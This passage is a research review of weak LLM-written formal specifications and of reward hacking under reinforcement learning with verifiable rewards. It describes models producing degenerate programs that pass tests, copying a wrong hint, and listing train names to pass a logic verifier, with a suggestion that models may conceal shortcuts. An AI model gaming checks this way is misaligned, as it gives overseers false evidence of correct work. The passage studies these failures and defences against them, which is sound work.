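Early studies often accepted partial postconditions. According to Prasetya and colleagues, a 2024 study by He and others found that 99% of the postconditions written by two small models were true of the correct programs. That figure does not measure whether the postconditions reject wrong programs, and a postcondition that is always true would count as a success. In the same year, Endres and others asked models for full postconditions, and the models failed to produce a correct one for about 39% of the programs.

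Prasetya and colleagues' own benchmark gives credit only for full specifications. They rewrote 40 HumanEval tasks so that models could not just recall them, and asked 24 models for each specification ten times. They compared every answer with their own specification on pairs of an input and a possible output. Some of the outputs are deliberately wrong, and a postcondition that accepts a wrong output is too weak. They generated more wrong outputs by running mutants of the correct programs.

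Although the hand-written tests ran every branch of each program, 32 (9.6%) of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that passed them failed once the researchers added automatically generated tests. Claude 3.7 did best, with 78% of its preconditions and postconditions correct. It dates from early 2025, so its score is a poor guide to current models, but the weakness of the hand-written tests does not depend on the model.

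No model solved a task about stutters, in which the program should return the string with the longest run of one repeated letter. Postconditions written by Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 passed 93% of the tests, but they wrongly counted runs of digits, such as 11, so a program that made the same mistake would satisfy them.

### Contest problems and the inputs that broke other people's programs

Agarwal and colleagues tested newer models on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model reads the problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. Codeforces has a supply of realistic wrong outputs, which are otherwise hard to find. After a contestant's program passes the official tests, other contestants can propose an input to break it, called a hack. The precondition should reject any input that the site rejected as invalid, and the postcondition should reject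 any wrong answer that a program gave to a valid input. On average, a problem has 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs.

A specification succeeds only if it passes every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications did so on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's on 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1%, and those of three open models on 21.5% to 25.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had covered only what a specification should accept. About 45% of its failures therefore accepted everything they should but also something they should not, compared with about 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

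Some of these specifications failed only because they accepted invalid inputs, which makes correct code hard to prove but does not admit wrong code. The set-up may also have encouraged loose specifications, because the models could check their drafts against three sample tests, all of which a specification should accept.

One problem asks for the whole numbers in a range to be split into pairs whose members share no factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that the two members not both be even. For the numbers 3 to 6, it accepts the pairs (3, 6) and (4, 5), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

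The other problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle, choosing the one with the smallest value of the squared perimeter divided by the area. From sticks of lengths 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1 and 5, a program can make three rectangles:

| Rectangle | Squared perimeter ÷ area | Full postcondition | GPT-5.3-Codex | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | 18 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 2 × 8 | 25 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
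| 1 × 8 | 40.5 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 3 × 3, from sticks not in the list | 16 | rejects | rejects | accepts |

GPT-5.3-Codex's specification left out the requirement that the value be as small as possible. Kimi K2.6's specification required only two pairs of equal lengths and did not compare them with the list. A program that returns four sticks of length 3 for every input would satisfy that postcondition, so it could be proved correct against it.

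### Tests that rely on the postcondition alone

Dafny allows a different kind of test because it reasons about the result of a call from the called code's postcondition, not its body. Suppose a correct findMax has the partial postcondition "the result is a member of the list", and a test asserts that its result for 5, 2, 10 is 10. Dafny cannot prove the assertion, because the postcondition also allows 5 and 2. A known answer can therefore test whether the specification determines the output for that input. The method needs adjusting for tasks with several right answers, such as sorting people by age, where even a full postcondition allows people of the same age to appear in any order.

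*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) applied tests of this kind to 110 Dafny programs. In different attempts at one program, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strong and a correct one. Dafny verified the code against all three, and only the tests exposed the two bad ones. The weak one allowed results below −1 and passed no tests. The researchers also ran negative tests, which should fail to verify, one at a time. If Dafny accepted one, they sent the resulting message to the model and asked it to try again.

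### Trivial specifications and nearly complete ones

Trivial specifications seem to be rare when something checks for them. *Re:Form* (2025) trained models to write verified Dafny programs and classified 115 failures. Of these, 60 had weak specifications, 51 could not be verified by Dafny, and 4 had trivial specifications. Many of the programs with weak specifications passed verification and failed only when the researchers compared their specifications with a reference, so a count of verified programs would have included those programs.

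*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) argues against reporting such a count as the only measure of quality. It separates three questions: whether the tool accepts the proof, whether the code refers to the specification it was supposed to meet, and whether that specification matches what the user wanted. An automatic check can answer the second question, but the result is weak evidence about the third. Code that never refers to the required specification can still state a meaningful postcondition of its own, and the required specification can itself be a statement that is always true.

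The concern predates these measurements. Agarwal and colleagues credit AlphaVerus, a 2024 system for generating verified Rust code, with identifying the problem under the name "specification misalignment". They describe Clover, another 2024 system, as reconstructing the code to detect weak specifications. If the specification of findMax requires only that the result be a member of the list, a model working from it may well write code that returns the first item, and comparing that code with the original program reveals the weakness. The method can miss the weakness if the model's code meets the missing requirement anyway, for example because the name findMax suggests it.

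### Negative tests in training

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (*AUXSPEC*, 2026) used tests of specifications to train models. In Lean, a postcondition can be a mathematical statement that a computer cannot run directly, such as one about all possible lists. They therefore pair each postcondition with a second version that Lean can execute, and state a theorem that the two agree on all valid inputs. Each test then only requires running the second version. Positive tests combine a valid input with the output of a reference solution. Negative tests contain either an invalid input or a valid input with a wrong output.

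They also rejected a kind of specification that such tests can miss. A postcondition may contain an algorithm for the answer and require the output to equal its result, much as the axioms for MYSTERY were a recursive program. If the algorithm is right, only the correct function satisfies the postcondition. If the algorithm is wrong and the program uses the same one, the program can be proved to meet the postcondition and still be wrong. Language models acting as judges looked for this fault and found it in 7.7% of the larger model's attempts at writing or repairing specifications during training.

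The reward for such an attempt was 0.1, compared with 0.2 for one that failed the tests and 1 for complete success. Wang and colleagues replayed the training records with a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.1. Whenever no attempt at a problem fully succeeded, the specifications with a built-in algorithm would have scored above the average for that problem, and training would have made them more common. Other rules prevented simpler ways of gaming the reward. A test counted only if it used something the model had written, since a test that just states "true" always passes, and attempts that treated the test inputs as special cases earned nothing.

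Training raised the larger model's single-attempt rate of accepted specifications from 4.5% to 65.7% on 300 held-out problems. One or two of the researchers then reviewed 100 specifications from the trained models that the tests and judges had accepted, and found 90 correct. All ten errors were in the precondition, where a mistake can make a proof vacuous.

Each check on the data set missed errors that a later check found. Wang and colleagues had other models write specifications for 3,037 problems, all of which passed the tests and the judges. Trying to prove that the two postconditions agree exposed errors in 31 of them. In 19 of these, the error was in the original postcondition, which the tests never run. A researcher then reviewed the 300 held-out problems by hand and found errors in 21. In nine cases, both postconditions contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so they agreed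 despite the error. Proving the reference programs correct revealed one error that the review had missed.

### Computing the strongest specification

A tool can derive a specification from the program instead of asking a model for one and looking for gaps. *LOUD* (Park, Peng and D'Antoni, 2025) computes the strongest properties that a given language can express about a program. The user supplies the program, a small language for writing properties, and definitions of any functions that language uses.

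For a function that reverses a list, "the output is no longer than the input" is true, but "the output is as long as the input" is stronger. If the specification language can only compare lengths, the second property is the strongest true one it can express. The identity function also satisfies this property, so the strongest specification in a language can still be partial.

The search, which extends the group's earlier tool Spyro, alternates between two checks. The tool first looks for a behaviour of the program that the proposed property rejects. If it finds one, the property is false, and the tool adds the behaviour to a list that later proposals must accept. Otherwise it looks for another true property that rejects everything the current one rejects, and more. If there is none, the current property is a strongest one.

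Park and colleagues apply the method to y = ax mod M, the remainder of a × x on division by M, as a way of assigning numbers x to M storage slots. The tool finds five properties that hold for every x:

- y is at least 0.
- y is less than M.
- If a = 0, then y = 0.
- If a = M, then y = 0.
- If a = −M, then y = 0.

A program that always returns 0 satisfies all five. Ruling it out requires a statement about which outputs can occur, and the tool computes such statements too. One of them implies that if M is prime, some nonzero a makes every number from 0 to M − 1 a possible output. For example, with M = 7 and a = 3, the inputs 0 to 6 give 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4.

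The same addition repairs the specification of a program that shuffles a list at random. Every shuffle satisfies "the output is a permutation of the input", but so does a sort, so the specification must also require that every permutation can occur.

The method has several limitations. Someone has to design a language rich enough to express what matters, and define its functions. Properties about what can occur make the search for the best property harder, because showing that an output is impossible means ruling out every x. The tool's guarantee holds only for programs whose inputs, loops and recursion stay within fixed bounds. The strongest specification describes what the program does, including any fault, and only a reader who knows what the program was meant to do will notice the fault.

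### Whether verification only moves the error

Advocates of verified code argue that people need to read only the specification, because a computer checks the proof. Guttag and colleagues argued in 1976 that a specification can be much shorter than an efficient program. People also do not have to read the proofs of correctness, which have a median length of about 160 lines for Wang and colleagues' 300 held-out problems.

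The objection is that the error moves into the specification. Agarwal and colleagues argue that as models get better at code and proofs, translating the user's intention into a specification becomes the bottleneck. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.3-Codex often wrote correct code for problems where its specification was wrong. Its specification failed on 187 problems that had a single correct output for every input and a program to test, and its Python program was correct on 153 of them (82%).

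That group contains only problems with failed specifications, so it does not show which task is harder in general. Wang and colleagues' results depend on how they scored the task. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded on their own problems and on Verina, an independent collection of 189 Lean problems.

| Model | Specification, own problems | Code, own problems | Specification, Verina | Code, Verina |
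|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7 | 93.0 | 77.8 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8 | 80.0 | 42.1 | 16.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.2 | 48.6 | 44.7 | 32.3 |

All seven leading models tested did better at code on the first set and better at specifications on the second. The first set also required a working executable version and the judges' approval, which makes specifications harder to get accepted. The measurements therefore don't show whether specifications are generally harder or easier to write than code.

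Less evidence exists on checking specifications than on writing them. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that ran but failed the tests and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. Human reviewers of Wang and colleagues' specifications found errors that the automatic checks had missed, but nobody tested whether reviewers given only the programs would have found as many. That comparison is needed to support the claim that specifications are easier to check than code.

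The objection is stronger when one model writes both the specification and the program. If the model thinks that 11 is a stutter, it will probably write both accordingly, and the proof will succeed. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, a weak specification often did little harm, because the programmer was already trying to write the right program. Verification adds most when the specification has been tested against wrong outputs from another source, such as the contestants who broke one another's programs on Codeforces.

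## 2025 and 2026: how reinforcement learning spreads programs that pass without solving the task

GenProg stops at the first program that passes its tests, and that program has no effect on how it solves other tasks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model that writes the programs, so a trick that passes on one task can become more common on others. RLVR gives a language model a task, samples several answers and runs a verifier on each. Answers that pass earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more probable, and the cycle repeats with new tasks. For coding tasks, the verifier usually runs the program on a set of tests.

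The reward depends only on whether the program passes. If a correct sort and a function that always returns an empty list both pass, both earn 1, and which one spreads depends mostly on how often the model already writes each.

### One training step

Suppose that on some task a model writes a correct program with probability 0.20, a degenerate program that passes with probability 0.30, and a failing program with probability 0.50. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a case of this kind. The model has a score for each answer. The softmax formula turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A policy-gradient step moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, which for a step of size 1 means

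change in score = probability × (reward − average reward).

The average reward here is 0.5, because half of the answers pass.

| | Correct | Degenerate | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change in score | +0.10 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| Old probability × e to the power of the change | 0.221 | 0.349 | 0.389 |
| Probability after (divided by the total, 0.959) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

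Policy-gradient training raises the degenerate program's probability by 21% and the correct program's by 15%. The model samples the degenerate program more often, so that program is rewarded more often, and each reward raises its score. A simpler method that discarded the failing answers would preserve the ratio between the two passing programs, ending at 0.60 for the degenerate one and 0.40 for the correct one.

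### Many steps

Repeating the step gives the following probabilities:

| Steps | Correct | Degenerate | Failing | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 59% |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 86% |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.94 | under 0.01 | over 99.9% |

At first, both passing programs become more likely as the failing programs become less likely. Once few failing programs remain, the degenerate program can gain probability only if the correct one loses it. The pass rate rises steadily, so someone watching only that number would miss that the correct program becomes rarer after the sixth step.

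The correct program eventually almost disappears. Write w for e raised to the power of a program's score. If the steps are very small, the scores of the two passing programs rise at rates proportional to their w, which keeps the difference 1/w(correct) − 1/w(degenerate) at its starting value of 1/0.20 − 1/0.30, or about 1.67. So w(degenerate) grows without limit, but 1/w(correct) never falls below 1.67, which means w(correct) never exceeds 0.6.

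If the correct program had started at 0.30 and the degenerate one at 0.20, the correct program would have taken over in the same way. A verifier that accepts wrong answers is harmless in this example as long as correct answers start out more common. Moya and colleagues caution that the effect comes from giving each answer its own score, and that a neural network may not show it.

### Why a trivial program can start ahead on a hard task

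A correct program requires many right decisions about the task, almost none of which a degenerate program needs. *Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026), a study of models learning to use unfamiliar software libraries, estimates the chance of a correct program as pᴷ, where K is the number of choices specific to the library and p is the typical chance of getting each one right. If p is 0.5 and K is 10, the model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts.

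A function that returns an empty list requires none of those choices, so its probability need not fall as the task gets harder. Suppose the model writes it 1% of the time on every task. It then starts out far less likely than the correct program on an easy task that the model usually solves, but ten times as likely on the task with ten choices.

These studies usually train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one task, often eight, and compares each reward with the group's average. If all the answers pass or all fail, the group has no effect on the model. With the probabilities above, about 1 group in 13 contains the degenerate program and about 1 in 125 contains a correct one. In nine out of ten groups with a passing answer, only the degenerate program gets a reward.

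This argument rests on how models generate text, and its weak point is the assumed 1%. Language models learn from code that people wrote, and people seldom write a sort that always returns an empty list. An answer the model never samples never earns a reward. The competent programmer hypothesis may therefore describe a language model better than it described GenProg, at least on tasks the model can sometimes solve.

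### Training a model to copy a wrong hint

Moya and colleagues also trained a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which is very small by current standards. Its task was to replace digits, not to write code. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing them, such as replacing 1 with 12 and 2 with 21. Under that rule, the correct answer for 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 is 121221122121. The verifier checks only the last two digits, so it accepts 1,024 of the 4,096 possible answers, only one of which is correct.

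Every prompt also includes a hint, a string of twelve digits that ends correctly but has a mistake earlier. An answer that copies the hint always passes, even though it is wrong. This is a property gap, so testing the model on more prompts would never expose it.

Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on example answers, starting with correct solutions and then adding examples that copied the hint. For the last 80 updates, they used a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers with a wrong last digit. The resulting model answered correctly 30.5% of the time and passed with a wrong answer 39.1% of the time.

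Training then ran for 20 rounds of GRPO, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt. On test prompts, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. These are averages over five runs, and both changes appeared in every run. With a starting mixture of 40% correct, 40% copied and 20% failing examples, the pass rate rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

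The setup strongly favours this outcome. The researchers taught the model to copy a hint that appeared in every prompt, and wrong answers that passed were already more common than correct ones when reinforcement learning began. Because copying worked on every prompt, each reward for it strengthened the habit on all of them. Training also didn't penalise drift from the starting model. The experiment shows how quickly a verifier can spread a shortcut that a model already uses, but it provides little evidence of how often models acquire one by themselves.

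However, the model could do the task. Nearly a third of its answers were correct at first, and the verifier accepted all of the correct ones, but they had almost disappeared after 320 sampled answers.

### When the wrong share grows

In the three-answer example, the outcome depends on which passing program starts ahead. Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition for models whose answers share parameters. Let q be the share of passing answers that are wrong. For the correct, the wrong but passing, and the failing answers, let s_C, s_W and s_F be the gradients of the logarithm of each group's probability, meaning the changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly make that group more common. With exact gradients and very small steps, q grows exactly when

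(s_W − s_C) · (s_C − s_F) + q |s_W − s_C|² > 0.

The second term is never negative and grows with q, so wrong answers that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can have either sign, and is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over failing ones also favour wrong answers over correct ones. With a separate score for each answer, the first term is −1 and |s_W − s_C|² is 2, so q grows only if it is already above one half.

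When answers share parameters, training can eventually reduce correctness even if only a minority of the passing answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues simulated a simplified problem in which the model chooses among fixed answers and two thirds of its choices pass at the start. When 10% of the passing answers were wrong, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

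Nobody can tell which case applies from the log of a training run, however many verdicts from the same verifier it contains. The prompts, answers and verdicts in the log would be identical if every passing answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only this record can guarantee to detect wrong answers, and that no correction based on it can guarantee to reduce them without also reducing correct ones.

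The proposed remedy is to check a sample of the passing answers properly. When the check finds a wrong answer, the correction pushes the model away from such answers. Correctness reached 95.2% when a random quarter of the passing answers, about 72 per run, were checked. In this experiment, a program could produce the labels because it can work out the right digits. On a real task, each label requires a person or a fuller check, so the oracle problem remains for a quarter of the passing answers.

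### Test suites that nobody weakened on purpose

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied tests that already had gaps. MBPP is a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and its extension, MBPP+, has about 105 per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, with the MBPP tests as the reward and, separately, with the MBPP+ tests, keeping the tasks, computing budget and other settings the same. Each version had five runs of 400 steps on 250 tasks. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main analysis and the criteria before the results existed.

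The model trained on the weak tests ended 0.20 percentage points behind on 292 other tasks, which were scored with the larger kind of suite. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. Zhang had decided to count a gap of up to 1.5 points as small, so the result met the criterion. During training, the model with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward, but there was no measurable difference in ability.

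About 15% of the programs rewarded for passing the weak tests failed the extra tests. This share barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Zhang classified all 2,821 of the failing programs under written rules and judged that 48% contained real errors. The others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input that the task did not allow, or a time limit. The share judged to contain real errors was 69% under an earlier version of the rules, and it fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests.

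The rewarded errors appear to have come from the model's existing habits. Zhang generated programs from the untrained models for 11 common kinds of error. In nine of them, the same wrong output made up at least as large a share of the wrong programs that passed as it did after training. For the most frequent error, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a search found no signs of deliberate tricks. They read like ordinary attempts that contain a mistake, which fits the competent programmer hypothesis.

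Even so, in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so training reinforced only incorrect programs. For two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, the shares were 13.7% and 13.9%. The share did not grow for any of the three models. New 800-step runs of the DeepSeek and Meta models also showed no growth, although the Meta runs would have failed to detect a rise of four percentage points more often than not.

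The evidence covers small models and short runs. Both versions of the Qwen model improved by less than three points on the other MBPP tasks, so training had changed them little. Harm that builds up slowly could have been too small to see. The evidence still shows that a leaky suite does not necessarily cause the kind of collapse seen in the digit experiment.

### Finding the leaks before training

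Zhang ran this comparison to fill a gap identified in an earlier audit. In 2026, Rajan examined two public sets of coding tasks, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, and found that between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Across 134 developer-submitted sets of results, models also had inflated scores on the tasks with weak tests. Zhang points out that these figures describe the tests, not the effect of training on them. A task counts as leaky if it accepts even one wrong solution, however rarely a model would write it.

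Zhang's audit takes 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculates what share of those that pass the original tests fail the extra ones. This share predicted on which tasks training would reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests of 18 tasks would have removed about half of the problem.

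A small sample can miss a leak, though. On three tasks where the audit found no leak, more than half of the rewards later went to programs that failed the extra tests. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these tasks at most four times in 16, so the audit had few passing programs to examine. Degenerate programs are most likely to start ahead of correct ones on hard tasks, where this kind of audit also has the fewest passing programs to examine.

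### Why one verifier caused a collapse and the other did not

Before reinforcement learning began, 56% of the passing answers in one study's digit task were wrong. In the other study's coding tasks, about 15% of the passing programs were counted as wrong, though roughly half of those were probably right. In the three-answer example, the wrong share grows if it starts above one half and shrinks if it starts below.

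A missing property can be more dangerous than a missing test input, even if both let through the same number of wrong answers. MBPP compares outputs with known answers on a few inputs, so a constant program fails unless all the expected answers are the same. Wrong programs pass MBPP when the tests miss the inputs on which they fail, and a mistake in one task is of little use in the next. The digit verifier never checks the first ten digits, so a single shortcut passes on every prompt.

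Other results that Zhang reviews support this reading. Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts at random and found that training tolerated error rates of up to 15% with little harm, because random errors do not keep rewarding the same program. In arithmetic tasks, Egashira and colleagues made a verifier accept the same wrong answers every time. The damage ranged from slower progress to collapse, and it depended more on which wrong answers the verifier accepted than on how many.

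An average error rate can even lead to the wrong prediction. Zhang describes a theory by Rad and colleagues in which wrong answers die out as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The digit verifier met that condition at the start, when it accepted every correct answer and 56% of the wrong ones. But the wrong answers took over because the accepted ones shared a single strategy.

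### Property-based tests as the reward

Kadam replaced stored answers with properties. The aim was to train a 32-billion-parameter model to use 12 software libraries that it barely knew, without any tests written by people. A program generates the checks from each library's source code, mainly from the declared types of inputs and outputs. The main reward for an answer then depends on how far it gets:

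| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| cannot be parsed | 0.0 |
| parses, but its imports fail | 0.1 |
| stops with an error | 0.3 |
| runs, but returns nothing | 0.5 |
| returns a value of the expected type | 0.7 |
| passes the property tests | 1.0 |

One of Kadam's examples uses Daft, a library for tables. It builds a table with the values 1, 2 and 3 and keeps the rows whose value is above 1. The shape test requires the result to have at most three rows. Here is how two degenerate programs do on checks of this kind:

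| Check | Always returns an empty table | Returns the table unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| type: the result is a table | passes | passes |
| shape: at most three rows | passes | passes |
| determinism: two runs agree | passes | passes |
| edge cases: empty, one-row and boundary inputs | passes if the test requires only a valid table | passes if the test requires only a valid table |
| assertions copied from the library's source | depends on the assertion | depends on the assertion |
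| known answer: the rows 2 and 3 | fails | fails |

The last row is not one of Kadam's checks. The determinism test rules out no function, for the reason given earlier for the leap-year program. A stricter shape test can help with some operations, as the same-length check did for sorting.

The partial credit also favours programs that return a constant. A program that returns an empty table earns at least 0.7 on any task that asks for a table. If a real attempt earns 1.0 when it works and 0.3 when it crashes, it must work more than four times in seven to average above 0.7. On a task that the model solves one time in five, the real attempt averages 0.44. The constant therefore earns more on hard tasks, where no answer may pass and the partial credit is meant to guide the model.

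Kadam's results do not show degenerate programs becoming dominant. Of the programs that passed the property tests, 91.2% also matched a reference program's output. The figure was 95.4% for tasks that need a single library call but 76.6% for complete programs. The trained model's success rate was 61.4% when scored by property tests on generated tasks and 51.8% when scored by reference output on tasks from official tutorials. The untrained model's rates were 28.5% and 21.4%. The gap therefore existed before training, and training did not widen it relative to each model's success rate.

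### The bonus for agreement

For complete programs, Kadam adds a bonus in case the property tests are too weak. It samples 16 programs for a task and gives each a bonus of 0.1 times the share of the group that produced the same output. This favours correct programs if they agree with one another and mistakes vary.

Degenerate programs do not vary in that way. Suppose 10 of the 16 programs return an empty table, the other 6 are correct, and all 16 pass the property tests. The empty table earns a bonus of 0.0625 and the correct output earns 0.0375. The bonus depends only on how common an output is, not on the task.

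The bonus's small weight does not limit its effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. If the other rewards are equal, all 16 programs would have the same reward without the bonus, and the group would not change the model. With the bonus, the normalized reward is +0.77 for each program that returns an empty table and −1.29 for each correct one. A bonus weight of 0.01 would give nearly the same numbers.

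The bonus helps whichever programs are in the majority, correct or wrong. When most are wrong, it adds to the advantage that policy-gradient training already gives them. Kadam acknowledges that agreement reduces the problem of rewarding wrong results but does not remove it. Counting votes among a model's own answers cannot replace a check that depends on the task, so other work in 2026 attacks the verifier before training or alters the task to expose degenerate answers.

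## 2026: checks that alter the task to expose degenerate answers

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains to show that a model can pass some verifiers by repeating information already in the task. The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a computer-generated collection that *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduced. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, including properties such as colour and length, and states whether each train travels east or west. The model must find a rule that explains the directions.

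The model writes its rule in Prolog, a programming language for logic. For example,

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red)

means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. The verifier runs the rule on the trains in the puzzle. The rule passes if it makes every eastbound train eastbound and no westbound train eastbound.

In the paper's example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The rule about red cars passes, but so does a list of two facts, eastbound(train0) and westbound(train1), which is useless for any other train. The list is another program with stored answers, and the model does not even have to guess the test cases, because the prompt contains all of them.

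### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues detect such lists with isomorphic perturbation testing, which checks a single model answer twice. The ordinary check, which they call extensional, uses the original puzzle. The isomorphic check uses a copy in which every train and car has a new name, while the colours, lengths and directions stay the same. In the example, train0 becomes t1, car0 becomes c1, train1 becomes t2 and car1 becomes c2.

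| Answer | Original puzzle (train0 east, train1 west) | Renamed puzzle (t1 east, t2 west) |
|---|---|---|
| a train with a red car is eastbound | train0 is eastbound: passes | t1 is eastbound: passes |
| eastbound(train0), westbound(train1) | train0 is eastbound: passes | no train is eastbound: fails |

An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

The tester has to choose carefully what to rename. In one puzzle, GPT-5 gave a rule in the requested form, but it listed cars by name, so that a train qualified if it had car0_1 or any other car on the list. Renaming only the trains would not have exposed this rule, because it names cars. The colours should keep their names, because the correct rule about red cars would fail if red became green. When the check serves as a reward, the new names must also be unpredictable. If train0 always became t1, a model could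 learn to list t1.

Helff and colleagues see GPT-5's version as a sign that training may push models to conceal their shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body" and the model supplied one. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a verifier that checked only for the requested form would reject the plain list and accept GPT-5's version.

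### How often models listed names

Each model answered 1,000 puzzles, 50 at each of 20 levels of difficulty. The eight models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. (The counts in the paper's table add up to 83, 41 and 459, a difference of one in each case.)

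The table below covers the models from the RLVR group that did best or used shortcuts most, along with two Olmo models whose training is public. The last column counts shortcuts as correct, as the ordinary check would have.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Solved in the hardest five levels | Score there with the ordinary check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
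| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |

GPT-5-nano solved almost none of the hardest puzzles, yet it would have ranked above GPT-5 under the ordinary check. It also accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts. Without it, there are still 4 shortcuts in the easier half and 128 in the harder half, so the link with difficulty does not depend on this model.

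The link with RLVR is less certain. Helff and colleagues could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Two of the three Olmo models had RLVR training and never took the shortcut, and GPT-5-mini never took it at low effort. The best hint within one family is that Olmo-3.1, which had the same training as Olmo-3 but more RLVR, took the shortcut 13 times in 1,000. That is a small number, and the models in the two groups also differ in ability and in how long they reason.

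All these counts come from one benchmark about trains. The test also cannot show how a closed model arrived at a list, because little besides its final answer is visible. Difficulty also had an effect in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives models multi-step tasks with software tools. Models with almost no exploits on its standard tasks had higher exploit rates on harder versions.

### Two training runs that differed only in the verifier

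To test whether the verifier causes the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each. They rewarded one copy using the extensional check and the other using the isomorphic check, kept everything else the same, and tracked both scores in both runs. The maximum reward was 10.

With the extensional check as the reward, the extensional and isomorphic scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. With the isomorphic check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

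This is stronger evidence than the comparison between models. It also adds to the digit experiment, in which copying the hint was already more common than solving the task when reinforcement learning began. The two scores in the Olmo run were equal at first, so listing names must have been rare. It spread anyway, probably because it works on every puzzle, as copying the hint does.

The experiment used one small model and one run per verifier, so the size of the gap may differ for other models. Helff and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation about scale.

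### What each check lets through

Renaming by itself is an invariance relation, which requires the rule to give each train the same direction before and after its name changes. The rule "every train is eastbound" satisfies this because constant functions satisfy every invariance relation. It fails only against the known directions, because train1 goes west. The list of names matches the known directions but fails the invariance relation.

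The isomorphic check combines the two requirements by comparing the rule's results on the renamed trains with their known directions. It therefore rejects both answers. It still accepts a rule that rests on a coincidence:

| Rule | Matches the original directions | Unchanged by renaming | Right about all new trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a red car | yes | yes | yes |
| is train0 | yes | no | no |
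| every train | no | yes | no |
| has a car that is not blue | yes | yes | no |

The last rule is wrong about a train whose only car is green. Renaming can't reveal this because it only relabels the same two trains, and both fit the wrong rule.

SLR-Bench limits such coincidences in its first five levels by pairing each eastbound train with a westbound one that differs only in the properties the hidden rule uses. From level 6, it draws the trains at random. If half of all trains have some irrelevant property, that property will match the directions of 20 trains by chance about once in a million puzzles. However, a model can combine many properties into one rule, which gives it many more chances to find a match.

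Testing the proposed rule on new trains would expose most coincidences. The generator starts from a hidden rule, so it can label as many new trains as needed. Testing against those labels amounts to comparing the answer with a reference solution. If every new train has one car, coloured red, blue, green, yellow or white with equal probability, the rule "not blue" gives the wrong direction three times in five. Five new trains would catch it 99% of the time.

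Comparison with one reference can reject answers that the task allows, just as it can reject a valid sort that puts records of equal age in a different order. The two trains in the example fit "red" and "not blue" equally well, so a model that chose the wrong one may still have reasoned well from what it had. The prompt asks for the shortest correct rule, which favours "red" here, but several rules of the same length can fit the same trains.

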